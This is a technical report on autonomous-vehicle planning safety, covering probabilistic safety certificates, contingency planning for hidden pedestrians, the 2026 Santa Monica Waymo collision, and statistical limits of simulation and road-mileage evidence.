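Yorie Nakahira's group at Carnegie Mellon University has also worked on how a controller should use a long-term safety probability. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificate for Long-term Safety* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2021) describes a tradeoff controllers usually face. Checking only the next instant is fast but lets small risks accumulate, while checking a long horizon can take so long that the car reacts too late.

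The group's answer is to estimate the long-term probability in advance and limit how fast it may fall from one moment to the next. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, apply this to a car approaching a junction. With $\epsilon$ as the allowed crash probability over the next $T$ seconds, the condition is

$$\frac{d\Psi}{dt} \ge -\kappa\,\big(\Psi - (1-\epsilon)\big)$$

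It resembles the filter in Derajić's dissertation but uses a probability instead of a distance. For example, if $\epsilon$ is 10% and $\kappa$ is 0.2 per second, then when the safety probability $\Psi$ is 0.95, it can fall by at most 0.01 per second. At 0.90 it cannot fall, and at 0.85 it must rise.

For a car with position $p$, speed $v$ and acceleration $u$, the condition becomes

$$\frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial v}\,u + \frac{\partial \Psi}{\partial p}\,v \ge -\kappa\,\big(\Psi - (1-\epsilon)\big)$$

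Suppose $\Psi$ is exactly 0.90 and the car is doing 6 m/s. Each extra metre per second lowers $\Psi$ by 0.05, and each metre closer to the junction lowers it by 0.01. The condition is then $-0.05u - 0.06 \ge 0$, where $u$ is the car's acceleration, so the car must brake at 1.2 m/s² or more. The controller can solve this almost instantly, however long a horizon $\Psi$ covers. *Online Adaptive Probabilistic Safety Certificate with Language Guidance* (2025) adds such a condition to a model predictive controller. The condition applies only to the current step but can cover a longer horizon than the plan does.

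In the 2025 junction test, run in the CARLA simulator, pedestrians crossed at random times from behind a parked truck. Wang and colleagues estimated $\Psi$ over 10 seconds by simulating many drives from each position and speed, and stored the results in a table. They then compared their controller with five others, over 50 runs for each starting point. The table gives the share of runs without a collision and the travel time for three of the six:

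| Start | Allowed crash probability | Limits the fall in $\Psi$ | Brakes at any estimated risk | TransFuser (learned planner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 m away at 2 m/s | 10% | 98%, 26.9 s | 100%, 55.5 s | 53%, 33.8 s |
| 120 m away at 6 m/s | 5% | 98%, 23.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 70%, 19.1 s |
| 60 m away at 2 m/s | 10% | 100%, 11.2 s | 98%, 22.6 s | 80%, 8.3 s |

The new controller was about as safe as the one that braked at any estimated risk and took 25% to 50% less time, but the evidence for its safety is much weaker than the evidence for the time saved. A result of 98% means one crash in 50 runs, which is consistent with a true crash probability of about 0.05% to 11%. A simple speed controller that ignored hidden pedestrians had no crashes from the first starting point, so that setting was probably easy.

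The 5% and 10% limits are also far higher than would be acceptable on a road. With a limit of one in a million, the stored table would have to distinguish probabilities too small to measure with any practical number of simulated drives. Wang and colleagues also used the same pedestrian model to build the table and to test the controller, but on a real street the model would be wrong to some degree. *Generalizable Physics-Informed Learning for Stochastic Safety-Critical Systems* (2024) notes that most methods of this kind need accurate risk estimates, which are hard to get.

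Even with a perfect table, the condition limits the crash probability only over the next 10 seconds, not over a whole trip. An hour contains 360 such periods, so a limit of one in a million for each allows a crash probability of up to 0.036% per hour.

### How errors grow with time

Forecasts of individual road users soon become too uncertain to use. If the car ahead might either hold its speed or accelerate at 1 m/s², its possible positions differ by half a metre after 1 second, 8 m after 4 seconds and 50 m after 10 seconds. A 30-second rollout therefore gives very little information about where anyone will be.

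A safety critic can estimate crash risk without those positions, by learning how often states like the current one have led to a crash. But its errors can also accumulate, because it learns each estimate from the next one. If every one-step comparison is off by up to $e$, the final estimate can be off by up to $e/(1-\gamma)$, or $100e$ at $\gamma = 0.99$. Without discounting, the error can grow with the number of steps left in the trip. An error of one in a million per step could then become 3.6% over an hour, as large as the risk calculated at the start. Discounting therefore reduces the possible error but distorts the estimate in a known way.

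### Better representations instead of longer rollouts

*GraphWorld* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2026) questions whether planners need to look further ahead. It defines long-horizon planning as making foresighted decisions while replanning, rather than carrying out a long plan. On this view, a planner needs a description of the present scene that contains signs of what is coming. Longer rollouts take more computing time, and their errors build up.

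The planner describes the scene with a graph that links the ego vehicle to nearby road users. In training, the network learns to make its features for the current moment resemble those for the next one, so the features come to include early signs of change. The planner uses these features to choose a trajectory without simulating the scene step by step.

Song and colleagues tested 6-second plans on nuScenes recordings. The table shows how often planned paths collided with the recorded positions of other road users, compared with the planner World4Drive:

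| Time ahead | World4Drive | GraphWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.16% | 0.03% |
| 3 s | 0.47% | 0.25% |
| 5 s | 1.50% | 1.29% |
| 6 s | 2.14% | 1.95% |
| Average over 1 to 6 s | 0.87% | 0.70% |

GraphWorld had fewer collisions at every point. It had 81% fewer than World4Drive at 1 second but only 9% fewer at 6 seconds, so these figures don't support Song and colleagues' claim that its advantage grows at 5 and 6 seconds. Every planner in the comparison got much worse at longer horizons. World4Drive's average distance from the human driver's path, for example, rose from 0.42 m at 1 second to 2.79 m at 6 seconds.

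Another result fits their argument better. When they trained the features to resemble those two steps ahead instead of one, the collision rate at 6 seconds rose from 1.95% to 2.09%, and with three steps it rose to 2.26%. DA-WAM also did worse when it predicted further ahead. In both cases, the more distant target seems to have been too uncertain to learn from.

The nuScenes test involves no replanning, because the car never carries out its plan. In Bench2Drive it does, which makes that benchmark a closer test of what Song and colleagues claim. Adding their method to the planner SparseDrive raised its driving score from 44.5 to 51.6 and the share of routes completed without a violation from 16.7% to 25.5%. Better features helped a planner that replans, but the result doesn't show that they can replace longer rollouts or a learned $V$, because Song and colleagues didn't test the same planner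 with either of those for comparison.

The graph also covers only a short distance. The best setting on nuScenes included only road users within 10 m, which a car at 10 m/s covers in one second. Other parts of the planner still receive data on more distant vehicles, but the graph would leave out the oncoming car in the van scene until it was within 10 m.

None of these tests measures the risk of rare crashes. The nuScenes validation set has 150 scenes with about 40 labelled moments each, or about 6,000 in total, so a collision rate of 0.03% corresponds to about two moments. The other road users follow their recordings and can't brake or swerve, so the rates show how often a plan conflicts with a recording of ordinary driving rather than how often the car would crash. A planner that really collided in 2% of its 6-second plans could not be allowed on a road. A planner could also halve its rate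 without changing its chance of a fatal crash, which might depend on a situation that none of the 150 scenes contains.

GraphWorld and a safety critic could work together, since both infer the future from the present state and avoid long rollouts. A critic produces a probability that engineers can compare with actual crash rates and keep below a limit, whereas GraphWorld's features influence the choice of trajectory without producing one.

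## Hidden road users and the cost of too much caution

A planner without a reliable crash probability can keep the vehicle clear of everywhere another road user could reach. Reachability analysis calculates this area, which grows as the planner looks further ahead. A pedestrian at the kerb who can move at 2 m/s could be anywhere within 2 m after 1 second and within 8 m after 4 seconds, which is more than the width of most two-lane streets. With enough time or enough road users, these areas block every path and the vehicle can only stop.

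### When every path is blocked

A single slow vehicle can hold up an overly cautious planner. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (Da, 2022) simulates an automated vehicle with a target speed of 10 m/s in the left lane and another vehicle moving at 1 m/s in the right lane. The slow vehicle may change lanes, so within a few seconds it could be in either one. It can't occupy both lanes at once, but a planner that has to avoid every possible position treats both as blocked. In 100 simulated drives, such a planner never overtook. It stayed behind the slow vehicle, even though that vehicle was often in the other lane, and averaged 5 m/s.

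*RACP* (Mustafa, Ornia and colleagues, 2025) notes that robotics researchers call excessive caution the "frozen robot" problem. It adds that a car that brakes early for an unlikely event is uncomfortable to ride in and confuses other road users.

A stopped car can be hit from behind, block an ambulance or hide a pedestrian from other drivers. It also fails to take its passengers where they want to go. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, groups of Waymo robotaxis sat motionless at junctions after the traffic lights failed, as Thubron reports in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*. The cars' software treated the dark signals as a four-way stop, which is the standard procedure. Thubron doesn't explain why the cars then failed to move off, so the incident illustrates the effects of a standstill but not necessarily the problem of growing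 reachable areas.

### How fast to pass a parked van

Hidden areas make planning harder because someone may already be in them. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) lists three Waymo collisions from October 2023 to April 2024 in which a bus, a delivery truck or an SUV hid the other road user. The injuries were minor, and the official reports assign no blame.

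Suppose a van is parked at the kerb beside the ego vehicle's lane, and a pedestrian may step out from behind it 12 m ahead. The brakes take effect after 0.5 seconds and slow the car at 8 m/s². To stop in time, the ego vehicle needs

$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{16} \le 12 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad v \le -4 + \sqrt{208} \approx 10.4 \text{ m/s}$$

That is about 38 km/h. The limit depends on the conditions:

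| Conditions | Highest speed that allows a stop |
|---|---|
| As above | 10.4 m/s |
| Wet road, braking at 4 m/s² | 8 m/s |
| Delay of 1 second | 8 m/s |
| Pedestrian steps out 3 m ahead | 4 m/s |

The impact speed rises steeply just above the limit. A car approaching at 11 m/s would hit the pedestrian at about 4 m/s, and one approaching at 13 m/s (47 km/h) would hit them at 9 m/s.

The last row of the table seems to require the car to slow to a crawl as it reaches the van. But the pedestrian also needs time to cross the gap between the van and the ego vehicle's path. If the gap is $g$ and the pedestrian moves at speed $w$, this takes $g/w$ seconds. A car that can't stop may still get its front past the pedestrian's line before then. With delay $\delta$ and braking $a$, one of the two is always possible if

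$$v \le 2a\left(\frac{g}{w} - \delta\right)$$

If a pedestrian walks at 1.5 m/s, a gap of 1 m allows the car to travel at 2.7 m/s, and a gap of 1.5 m allows 8 m/s. But a child running at 3 m/s crosses 1.5 m in half a second, before the brakes have taken effect, so no speed above zero meets the condition. Even when the condition holds, someone could run into the side of the car.

The planner's response to the pedestrian who may step out 12 m ahead depends on how it treats that possibility. If the ego vehicle is driving at 13 m/s, slowing to 10 m/s for the last 40 m before the van delays it by about 1 second. Suppose the planner counts hitting a pedestrian as equivalent to a million seconds of delay, or about 12 days.

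| What the planner assumes | What it does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian is there and will step out | Stops short of the van and waits | The lane is about to be blocked |
| A pedestrian may step out | Slows to 10.4 m/s or less | It must be able to stop |
| The probability is 1 in 10,000 | Slows to 10 m/s | Expected crash cost of 100 seconds at 13 m/s |
| The probability is 1 in 10 million | Stays at 13 m/s | Expected crash cost of 0.1 seconds |

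In the first case, the car could keep waiting for a nonexistent person until the van drives away. In the last, it accepts a crash that a one-second delay could have prevented, and a chance constraint of one in a million would allow the same choice. The probability also has to suit the place, since a figure that is right for an industrial estate at night would be far too low outside a school in the morning.

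### A plan with branches

The car can slow down for a possible pedestrian without committing itself to a stop. A contingency plan makes this explicit. It has a shared first part, which must be safe however the scene develops, followed by a separate continuation for each possibility:

```
                          ┌── nobody appears ──────> pass the van, then speed up
13 m/s ── slow to 10 m/s ─┤
                          └── pedestrian appears ──> brake at 7 m/s² and stop

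          shared first part       separate continuations
```

The first part has to be the same in both branches because the planner can't yet determine which one it is in. It also has to leave both continuations possible. If the car held 13 m/s, the lower branch would end in a crash.

Cui, Casas and colleagues gave an early version of the objective in *LookOut* (2021):

$$\min_{\tau_{0:t}} \Big[\, \max_i\, c(\tau_{0:t}, Y_i) + \sum_i p_i\, g(x_t, Y_i) \Big]$$

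- $\tau_{0:t}$ is the shared part, from now until time $t$.
- $Y_i$ is one possible future of the other road users, and $p_i$ is its probability.
- $c$ is the cost of the shared part. The maximum makes the planner judge this part by the future in which it does worst.
- $g(x_t, Y_i)$ is the cost of the best continuation for future $Y_i$, starting from the state $x_t$ in which the shared part ends.

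Four plans for the van show how this objective differs from others. The penalties are in seconds of delay, and the 50 for hard braking includes discomfort and the risk of being hit from behind.

| Plan | Cost if nobody appears | Cost if a pedestrian appears |
|---|---|---|
| Hold 13 m/s, brake hard if needed | 0 | 1,000,000 (crash) |
| Slow to 10 m/s, brake hard if needed | 1 | 50 |
| Slow to 5 m/s, brake gently if needed | 5 | 10 |
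| Stop short of the van in any case | 30 | 30 |

A planner that considers only the most likely future holds 13 m/s, because nobody appears in it. A planner that minimizes the worst result slows to 5 m/s, however unlikely the pedestrian is. If it must also find a single trajectory that works in both futures, it stops, because the middle two plans depend on seeing whether anyone appears.

When the planner weights each branch by its probability, its choice depends on how likely a pedestrian is to appear. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, slowing to 10 m/s has an average cost of about 1, and the planner chooses it. If the probability is 20%, the average cost is 10.8 for slowing to 10 m/s and 6 for slowing to 5 m/s, so the planner chooses the lower speed. The choice changes at a probability of about 9%.

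At a probability of one in 10 million, however, the same objective favours 13 m/s. It weights the cost of a crash by the probability of the continuation in which the crash happens, so a small probability can shrink even a very large cost. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review of the field from January 2026 by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, also weights the cost of each branch, but it makes safety a hard constraint in every branch. Under that constraint, the car slows to 10 m/s even at one in 10 million. The review also suggests ending each branch in a terminal safe set, so that the safety guarantee continues beyond the planning horizon. The guarantee covers only the branches in the tree, so it does not protect a pedestrian whom the tree leaves out.

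### LookOut

Cui and colleagues built LookOut at Uber's former self-driving unit. It detects road users with lidar and a detailed map, then forecasts several futures for the whole scene. Ordinary sampling tends to produce many similar futures and miss rare ones, so the team trained the forecasting network to produce futures that require different responses from the ego vehicle. Two futures that differ only in how a car far behind the ego vehicle moves are of little use to the planner. A second network estimates the probability of each future.

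The planner then considers about 240 short first parts and about 260 continuations for each, or some 62,000 combinations. It chooses the first part with the lowest total cost and replans every tenth of a second.

They tested LookOut in simulated drives of about 18 seconds, based on difficult scenes from real recordings. To isolate the effect of branching, they also gave LookOut's forecasts to an older planner that seeks one trajectory with the lowest average cost:

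| Version | Drives with a collision | Average progress |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut | 7.9% | 62.7 m |
| Equal probabilities for all futures | 9.1% | 60.2 m |
| No training for different responses | 11.0% | 68.8 m |
| Single trajectory instead of branches | 12.8% | 55.9 m |

The branching planner crashed less often and also got further, so its safety gain didn't come just from driving more slowly. But the percentages are based on 164 drives, with 13 crashes for LookOut and 21 for the single-trajectory version, and chance may account for part of that difference. The best competing system crashed in 8.5% of drives, just one more crash than LookOut.

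LookOut cannot strictly guarantee that a plan avoids collisions, because it only penalizes them when scoring plans. The futures it considers and their probabilities come from networks trained on recordings made by careful expert drivers, so they are biased towards safe endings.

### Reacting to what other drivers do

Da defends branching with a proof. The usual safety condition requires one trajectory that avoids every movement the other road users could make. Da replaces the trajectory with a strategy, which assigns a trajectory to each possible future, and sets two conditions:

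1. **Causality.** If two futures are identical up to a certain moment, the ego vehicle must do the same thing in both until it has had time to notice the difference. Da allows a sensing delay of 0.1 seconds.
2. **Safety.** Each trajectory must avoid collisions in its own future, but not in the others.

The proof relies on one of the futures turning out to be the real one. Until the car can tell that future apart from the others, the first condition makes all the remaining trajectories identical, so the car is already following the right one. The second condition ensures that this trajectory has no collision.

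In the overtaking example, the ego vehicle starts to pass. If the slow vehicle stays in its lane, the ego vehicle carries on. If it moves left, the ego vehicle uses the lane it has just vacated. Da compared a planner of this kind with one that had to avoid all reachable areas with a single trajectory:

| Scenario and result | Single trajectory | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow vehicle in the next lane: ego vehicle overtakes | 0% | 100% |
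| Uncontrolled junction: ego vehicle goes first | 12% | 36% |
| Oncoming vehicle turns left: ego vehicle goes first | 34% | 57% |
| Merging into dense traffic: ahead of the fourth vehicle | 30% | 88% |
| Merging into dense traffic: collision | 16% | 5% |

The strategy planner had no collisions in the first three scenarios, though going first isn't always better. In the merging test, the more cautious planner also crashed more often. Da attributes the collisions in that test to scripted drivers, some of whom closed in on the ego vehicle from both ends of a gap.

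Da's baseline uses plain reachable sets and must show in advance that its whole plan is safe, so its results don't represent every planner that uses reachable sets. The design by Pek and Althoff, described earlier, only needs to check a short section of its plan and have a fallback. It could probably overtake in some of these cases, but Da didn't test it. The overtaking scenario also excludes a lane change when the ego vehicle is just about to pass, on the grounds that such a move would be malicious.

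A strategy also depends on the car's sensors continuing to work. If they fail just after the car has made a plan, it can't determine which branch to follow. Da accepts this and argues that the car needs a separate fallback for such a failure, possibly one that avoids all reachable areas, though such a path may not exist either.

### When the branches separate

A contingency planner has to set a branching time, the moment by which it should be clear which future is happening. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 10 m/s, 30 m from a point where an oncoming driver may turn across its path. Braking at 5 m/s², it needs 10 m to stop, ignoring any delay. With a branching time of 2 seconds, the car can hold its speed for 20 m and still stop. If the driver's intention becomes clear only after 2.5 seconds, 5 m remain, and the car reaches the other vehicle at about 7 m/s. A later branching time is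 safer, but the car has to slow down sooner because the part of the plan shared by all futures must be safe for longer.

Mustafa and colleagues warn that earlier planners could cause a collision if they misjudged this time. Their planner updates the probability of each intention as it observes the other driver. For example, suppose a driver is equally likely to yield or go, and a driver who means to yield is four times as likely to brake slightly. Seeing slight braking then raises the probability of yielding to 80%. The planner reweights the branches to match, so the car can adjust gradually before they separate.

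Zheng and colleagues distinguish reactive methods, which respond once the car has detected such an event, from proactive ones, which prepare while several outcomes are still possible. They find that engineers mostly use reactive methods for faults inside the car, such as a failed sensor, and increasingly use proactive ones for other road users. Reacting is enough only if the car isn't yet in an inevitable collision state when it detects the event. In the van example, a car travelling at 13 m/s that can't swerve is already in that state when the pedestrian comes into view.

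The review also notes that most contingency planners don't explicitly account for hidden areas. Their branches cover only what visible road users might do next, so they leave out a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

### A planner for vehicles it cannot see

Nyberg and colleagues added hidden road users to a contingency planner in July 2026. Its objective is

$$\min_{\pi}\; J(\pi, \mu^{\text{hope}}) \quad \text{subject to no collision under any } \mu \in M$$

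Here $\pi$ is the ego vehicle's policy, meaning what it will do in each situation, and $J$ is its cost. $M$ contains every way the surroundings could develop under the planner's assumptions. In $\mu^{\text{hope}}$, visible road users move as predicted and nobody emerges from a hidden area. The planner therefore minimizes $J$ for $\mu^{\text{hope}}$ but accepts only plans that are safe in every case in $M$. For the parked van, it would slow to 10 m/s whatever the probability of a pedestrian, because that is the safe plan with the lowest $J$ if nobody appears.

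The hidden area changes as the car moves. If the sensors showed a now-hidden stretch of road to be empty a moment ago, a vehicle can be there only if it has had time to drive in. Observing empty road therefore helps the planner rule out some hidden vehicles, and the planner takes into account that it will have more observations later.

Every 0.2 seconds, the planner builds a tree covering the next 5 seconds:

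1. It generates 128 possible speed profiles from the current state.
2. It discards any that would hit a visible road user in the hopeful case.
3. It discards any that end in a state without a safe fallback. The fallback is full braking after one planning cycle, and it must avoid everywhere a visible or hidden road user could be.
4. It sorts the rest into 32 groups by speed, keeps the cheapest in each group, and generates another 128 continuations from each of these.
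5. After five levels, it chooses the cheapest complete plan. If no plan is left, the car carries out the fallback from the previous cycle.

This amounts to as many as 16,512 short profiles per cycle, with 128 at the first level and 4,096 at each of the other four.

The test scenario is a road over a crest. The ego vehicle starts at 14 m/s, has a target speed of 15 m/s, and can brake at 5 m/s². Its view normally extends 50 m ahead but shrinks to 15 m at the crest, and a stationary vehicle may be just beyond. By the stopping formula, with a delay of 0.2 seconds, the ego vehicle can stop within 15 m only if it is travelling at 11.3 m/s or less. At 15 m/s it would need 25.5 m to stop and would hit the stationary vehicle at about 10 m/s.

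Nyberg and colleagues ran three versions of the planner, with and without the hidden vehicle:

| Version | Hidden vehicle present | Road clear |
|---|---|---|
| Considers only visible vehicles | Can't stop in time | Stays close to 15 m/s |
| The same, with a safety filter for hidden vehicles | Emergency braking, stops just in time | Emergency braking, then rapid acceleration until the filter limits it again |
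| Full contingency planner | Has already slowed, stops in time | Slows early, without emergency braking |

The filter alone was enough to prevent the crash. The contingency planner's advantage is that it slows the car smoothly in advance instead of braking hard unnecessarily, which matters to passengers and anyone driving behind.

The experiment is a single simulated scenario in which the car can change only its speed. The planner knows the shape of the crest beforehand and detects everything in view perfectly. The guarantee covers only hidden vehicles that keep to the assumed limits. To allow for missed detections, Nyberg and colleagues suggest treating the edges of the visible area as hidden. The guarantee would then hold only if the enlarged hidden area contained everything the sensors had missed.

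### The collision in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The most detailed official account is *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

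Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one, walked to its front, and quickly crossed the road between it and a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV. The robotaxi braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and didn't need to go to hospital. The fire department examined her before she was released, according to the *Los Angeles Times* (2026) in *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*.

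In *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), Waymo gave its own account and said it had contacted NHTSA the same day. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, quotes the speeds from that statement. The official accounts leave several important figures open:

| | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Approach speed | 17 mph (7.6 m/s) | NTSB and Waymo |
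| Impact speed | Under 6 mph (2.7 m/s) | Waymo only |
| Speed limit at the point of impact | 25 mph | NTSB |
| Distance past the end of a 15 mph zone | About 40 ft (12 m) | NTSB |
| Speed inside the 15 mph zone | Not given by either agency | |
| Distance to the girl when she came into view | Not given by either agency | |

Waymo says its software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge. By its figures, braking removed about seven-eighths of the car's kinetic energy before impact. Waymo also says, based on its peer-reviewed model, that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at that speed has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

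This comparison covers only the response after the girl became visible. The car had set its approach speed earlier, while the queue still hid her. If the modelled driver also approached at 17 mph, the comparison doesn't show whether a careful driver would have gone more slowly past a line of stopped vehicles outside a school.

NHTSA (2026) is examining that earlier decision. On 28 January it opened a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of Waymo's system. The agency is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, with children nearby. It also plans to examine whether the cars obey speed limits around schools and what this car did after the impact. In its opening document, NHTSA describes the SUV as double-parked, whereas the NTSB places it in the queue.

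The published figures don't show that the car was speeding. It had been driving at 17 mph, 8 mph below the limit at the point of impact. It could have left the slower zone at 15 mph and reached 17 mph within about 6 m at an ordinary acceleration of 1 m/s², but it could also have been driving at 17 mph inside the zone.

They also don't show what approach speed would have prevented the collision. Calculating it requires the distance at which the girl came into view, the delay before braking and the braking force. In the example of the parked van, an extra 0.6 m/s turned a safe stop into an impact at 4 m/s, but without those three figures nobody can tell whether the margin in Santa Monica was as narrow. When the NTSB published its account on 3 March, it was still investigating all aspects of the crash and had not determined the probable cause.

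## What tests and road data can show

Investigators may eventually explain the Santa Monica crash, but a single crash can't show how often a planner gets a car into trouble. That takes many tests or many miles. For far-future crash risk, the probability of a crash after the plan ends, each kind of evidence has its own weakness:

| Evidence | Can it include a crash after the plan ends? | Main weakness |
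|---|---|---|
| Replayed recordings | Only within the scoring window, often 4 s | Every test starts from a state that a human driver reached |
| Closed-loop simulation | Yes, if the run lasts long enough | Simulated road users may not behave like real ones |
| Generated rare scenes | Yes, if the run lasts long enough | The true frequency of the scenes may be unknown |
| Public-road mileage | Yes | Serious crashes are rare, and a crash count doesn't show which part of the system failed |

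### Short scores and longer drives

In an open-loop test, the planner's choices don't affect its later inputs. In NAVSIM, for example, the planner proposes one trajectory per scene and does not replan.

A 4-second score can't detect a crash that comes after 8 seconds, just as it missed the head-on crash in the van scene. Scoring thousands of similar scenes wouldn't fix this. A later scene from the same recording wouldn't reveal the crash either, because it would start from where the human driver had gone rather than where the planner would have taken the car.

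Dauner and colleagues compared open-loop and closed-loop tests on nuPlan. A simple network that received only the centre line of the route and the ego vehicle's past motion had the best open-loop score, 86 out of 100. It had no information about other road users and scored 54 in closed-loop tests with reactive traffic. PDM-Closed scored 42 in the open-loop test and 92 in the closed-loop one. The open-loop score measured how closely a plan matched the human driver's path, which a planner can often predict from the car's recent motion.

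NAVSIM's rules are a better guide to closed-loop performance than distance from a human path, but they are still imperfect. Cao and colleagues found that the best existing open-loop method explained about 70% of the variation in planners' closed-loop scores. Their own method, which explained about 80%, adds tests from artificially rendered scenes near where the planner's first trajectory might have taken the car, so a bad final state can lower the score. Guan and colleagues conclude that distance from a recorded path is, by itself, limited evidence of safe driving.

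Waymo also considers replayed recordings insufficient, because the surrounding traffic is "completely indifferent to your actions". It says closed-loop simulation, in which other drivers react, is critical.

A closed-loop test can be far too small to measure rare crashes. Bench2Drive has 220 routes. If they were a random sample of driving, a planner that completed all of them without a crash could still crash on more than 1% of similar routes.

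### Crash rates from simulated traffic

A larger simulation can estimate a crash rate directly. *TeraSim* (2025) describes a simulator that generates continuous traffic instead of a fixed list of scenes. Its developers used it to test the planner of Autoware Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in about 6,000 runs. They gave the planner the true positions of other road users and states of traffic lights, so perception errors couldn't cause a crash. The simulated vehicle crashed about once every 240 miles.

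Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the Autoware Universe driving software in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about once every 330 miles. Neither result applies to commercial robotaxis, which use different software. They propose that third parties offer such assessments as a service.

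The human baseline needs as much care as the simulation. *TeraSim* gives the human rate as 1.86 crashes per million miles and Autoware's as about 2,000 times higher. That human figure is close to the national number of police-reported crashes per mile, which counts a two-car crash once. A test of one automated car counts every crash that car is in, so the comparable human rate is the number of crashed vehicles per mile. Waymo explains this mismatch on its safety data page and gives a national rate of 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. With that baseline, Autoware's rate in *TeraSim* is still about 1,300 times higher.

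A simulated crash rate also depends on how often each kind of scene occurs:

$$\text{crashes per mile} = \sum_k f_k\, q_k$$

Here $f_k$ is how often scene type $k$ occurs per mile, and $q_k$ is the probability that the car crashes in it. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once every 100,000 miles, and the car hits them 2% of the time. This adds 0.2 crashes per million miles. If it actually happens once every 10,000 miles, the same planner behaviour adds 2 crashes per million miles.

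Engineers can generate rare scenes more often than they occur, as long as they correct the results for this afterwards. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* proposes a compact version of this approach, with 118 selected cases of 15 seconds each. The system passes or fails each case, and learned weights convert the results into an estimated accident rate. Together, the cases contain less than half an hour of driving, so the estimate relies heavily on the selection and the weights. If the cases were random draws, passing all of them would show only that the failure rate per case was probably below 2.5%.

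### Who checks the generated scenes

In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates scenes for testing the company's cars. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, the model is an adaptation of Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general world model, which learned from a very large collection of videos. The adapted model produces matching camera images and lidar data, so engineers can test perception as well as planning.

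Engineers can control a simulated scene in three ways. They can change the car's actions to see what would have happened if it had driven differently. They can change the road layout, the signals and the behaviour of other road users. Or they can describe a change in words, such as different weather or a different time of day. The model can also turn dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would record. A version that needs less computation handles longer scenes, such as two vehicles negotiating a narrow lane. Crash risk beyond a short horizon matters most in these longer scenes.

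Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado and a flooded residential area. The announcement doesn't show whether Waymo had tested a case like the San Antonio flood, which came two months later.

The announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluations. A realistic picture of an elephant on the road doesn't show that the elephant moves realistically, or that the model generates a collision when one should occur. Collisions are especially important to check because other driving world models have shown a bias towards safe endings. Waymo could partly check this by generating outcomes for real conflicts and comparing them with what happened.

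A company has to check separately that its simulator produces events about as often as they happen on the road. For common events, such as hard braking by the car ahead, it can compare the simulator with its own fleet's records. It can also let simulated human drivers drive for millions of miles and check that they crash about as often as real ones. The fleet has no records of events it has never met, so simulating one can reveal a fault but can't provide a crash rate.

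Developers do most of this checking. Waymo uses an AI program called the Critic to look for bad driving in tens of billions of simulated miles, but that doesn't show whether the simulated traffic is realistic. Outsiders such as Liu and colleagues can run tests if a company gives them access to its system. Regulators could require companies to disclose the frequencies they assume and the data behind them. The new United Nations rules rely largely on manufacturers' own evidence, so their effectiveness depends heavily on how closely the authorities examine it.

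### What a clean record proves

Road driving supplies the right frequencies automatically, at least for the roads and conditions in which the car drives. The difficulty is the number of miles. If crashes happen independently at a rate $\lambda$ per mile, the probability of having none in $n$ miles is

$$P(0) = e^{-\lambda n}$$

Setting the probability of no failures in $n$ miles to 5% gives $\lambda \approx 3/n$, the upper limit on the failure rate per mile at 95% confidence. A million miles without a failure therefore show only that the rate is probably below three per million miles. A system that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of completing that test without a failure.

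The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. With one per 100 million as a round figure, a record without deaths gives these limits:

| Miles without a death | Upper limit on the rate | Compared with human driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 per million | 300 times as high |
| 10 million | 3 per 10 million | 30 times as high |
| 100 million | 3 per 100 million | 3 times as high |
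| 300 million | 1 per 100 million | The same |

Even a system twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 300 million miles without a death, so a company has to drive further and allow for some deaths in the calculation.

Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 220 million driverless miles, according to City Journal's *Are Autonomous Cars More Dangerous Than Uber Drivers?*. Neither victim was riding in the Waymo. Two crashes over that distance are consistent with a true rate of about 0.1 to 3.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. That range includes the national fatality rate, which is only loosely comparable because it counts deaths instead of crashes and includes freeways and country roads. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven enough to test for a difference in fatal crashes.

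### Waymo's crash record

For less severe crashes, the evidence is much stronger. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with police records for human-driven passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways. Treating the human benchmark as exact, the crash counts give the 95% ranges in the last column:

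| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

The first row is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with an expected 58. The ranges account for chance but not for errors in the benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and the reduction would be smaller but still about 74%.

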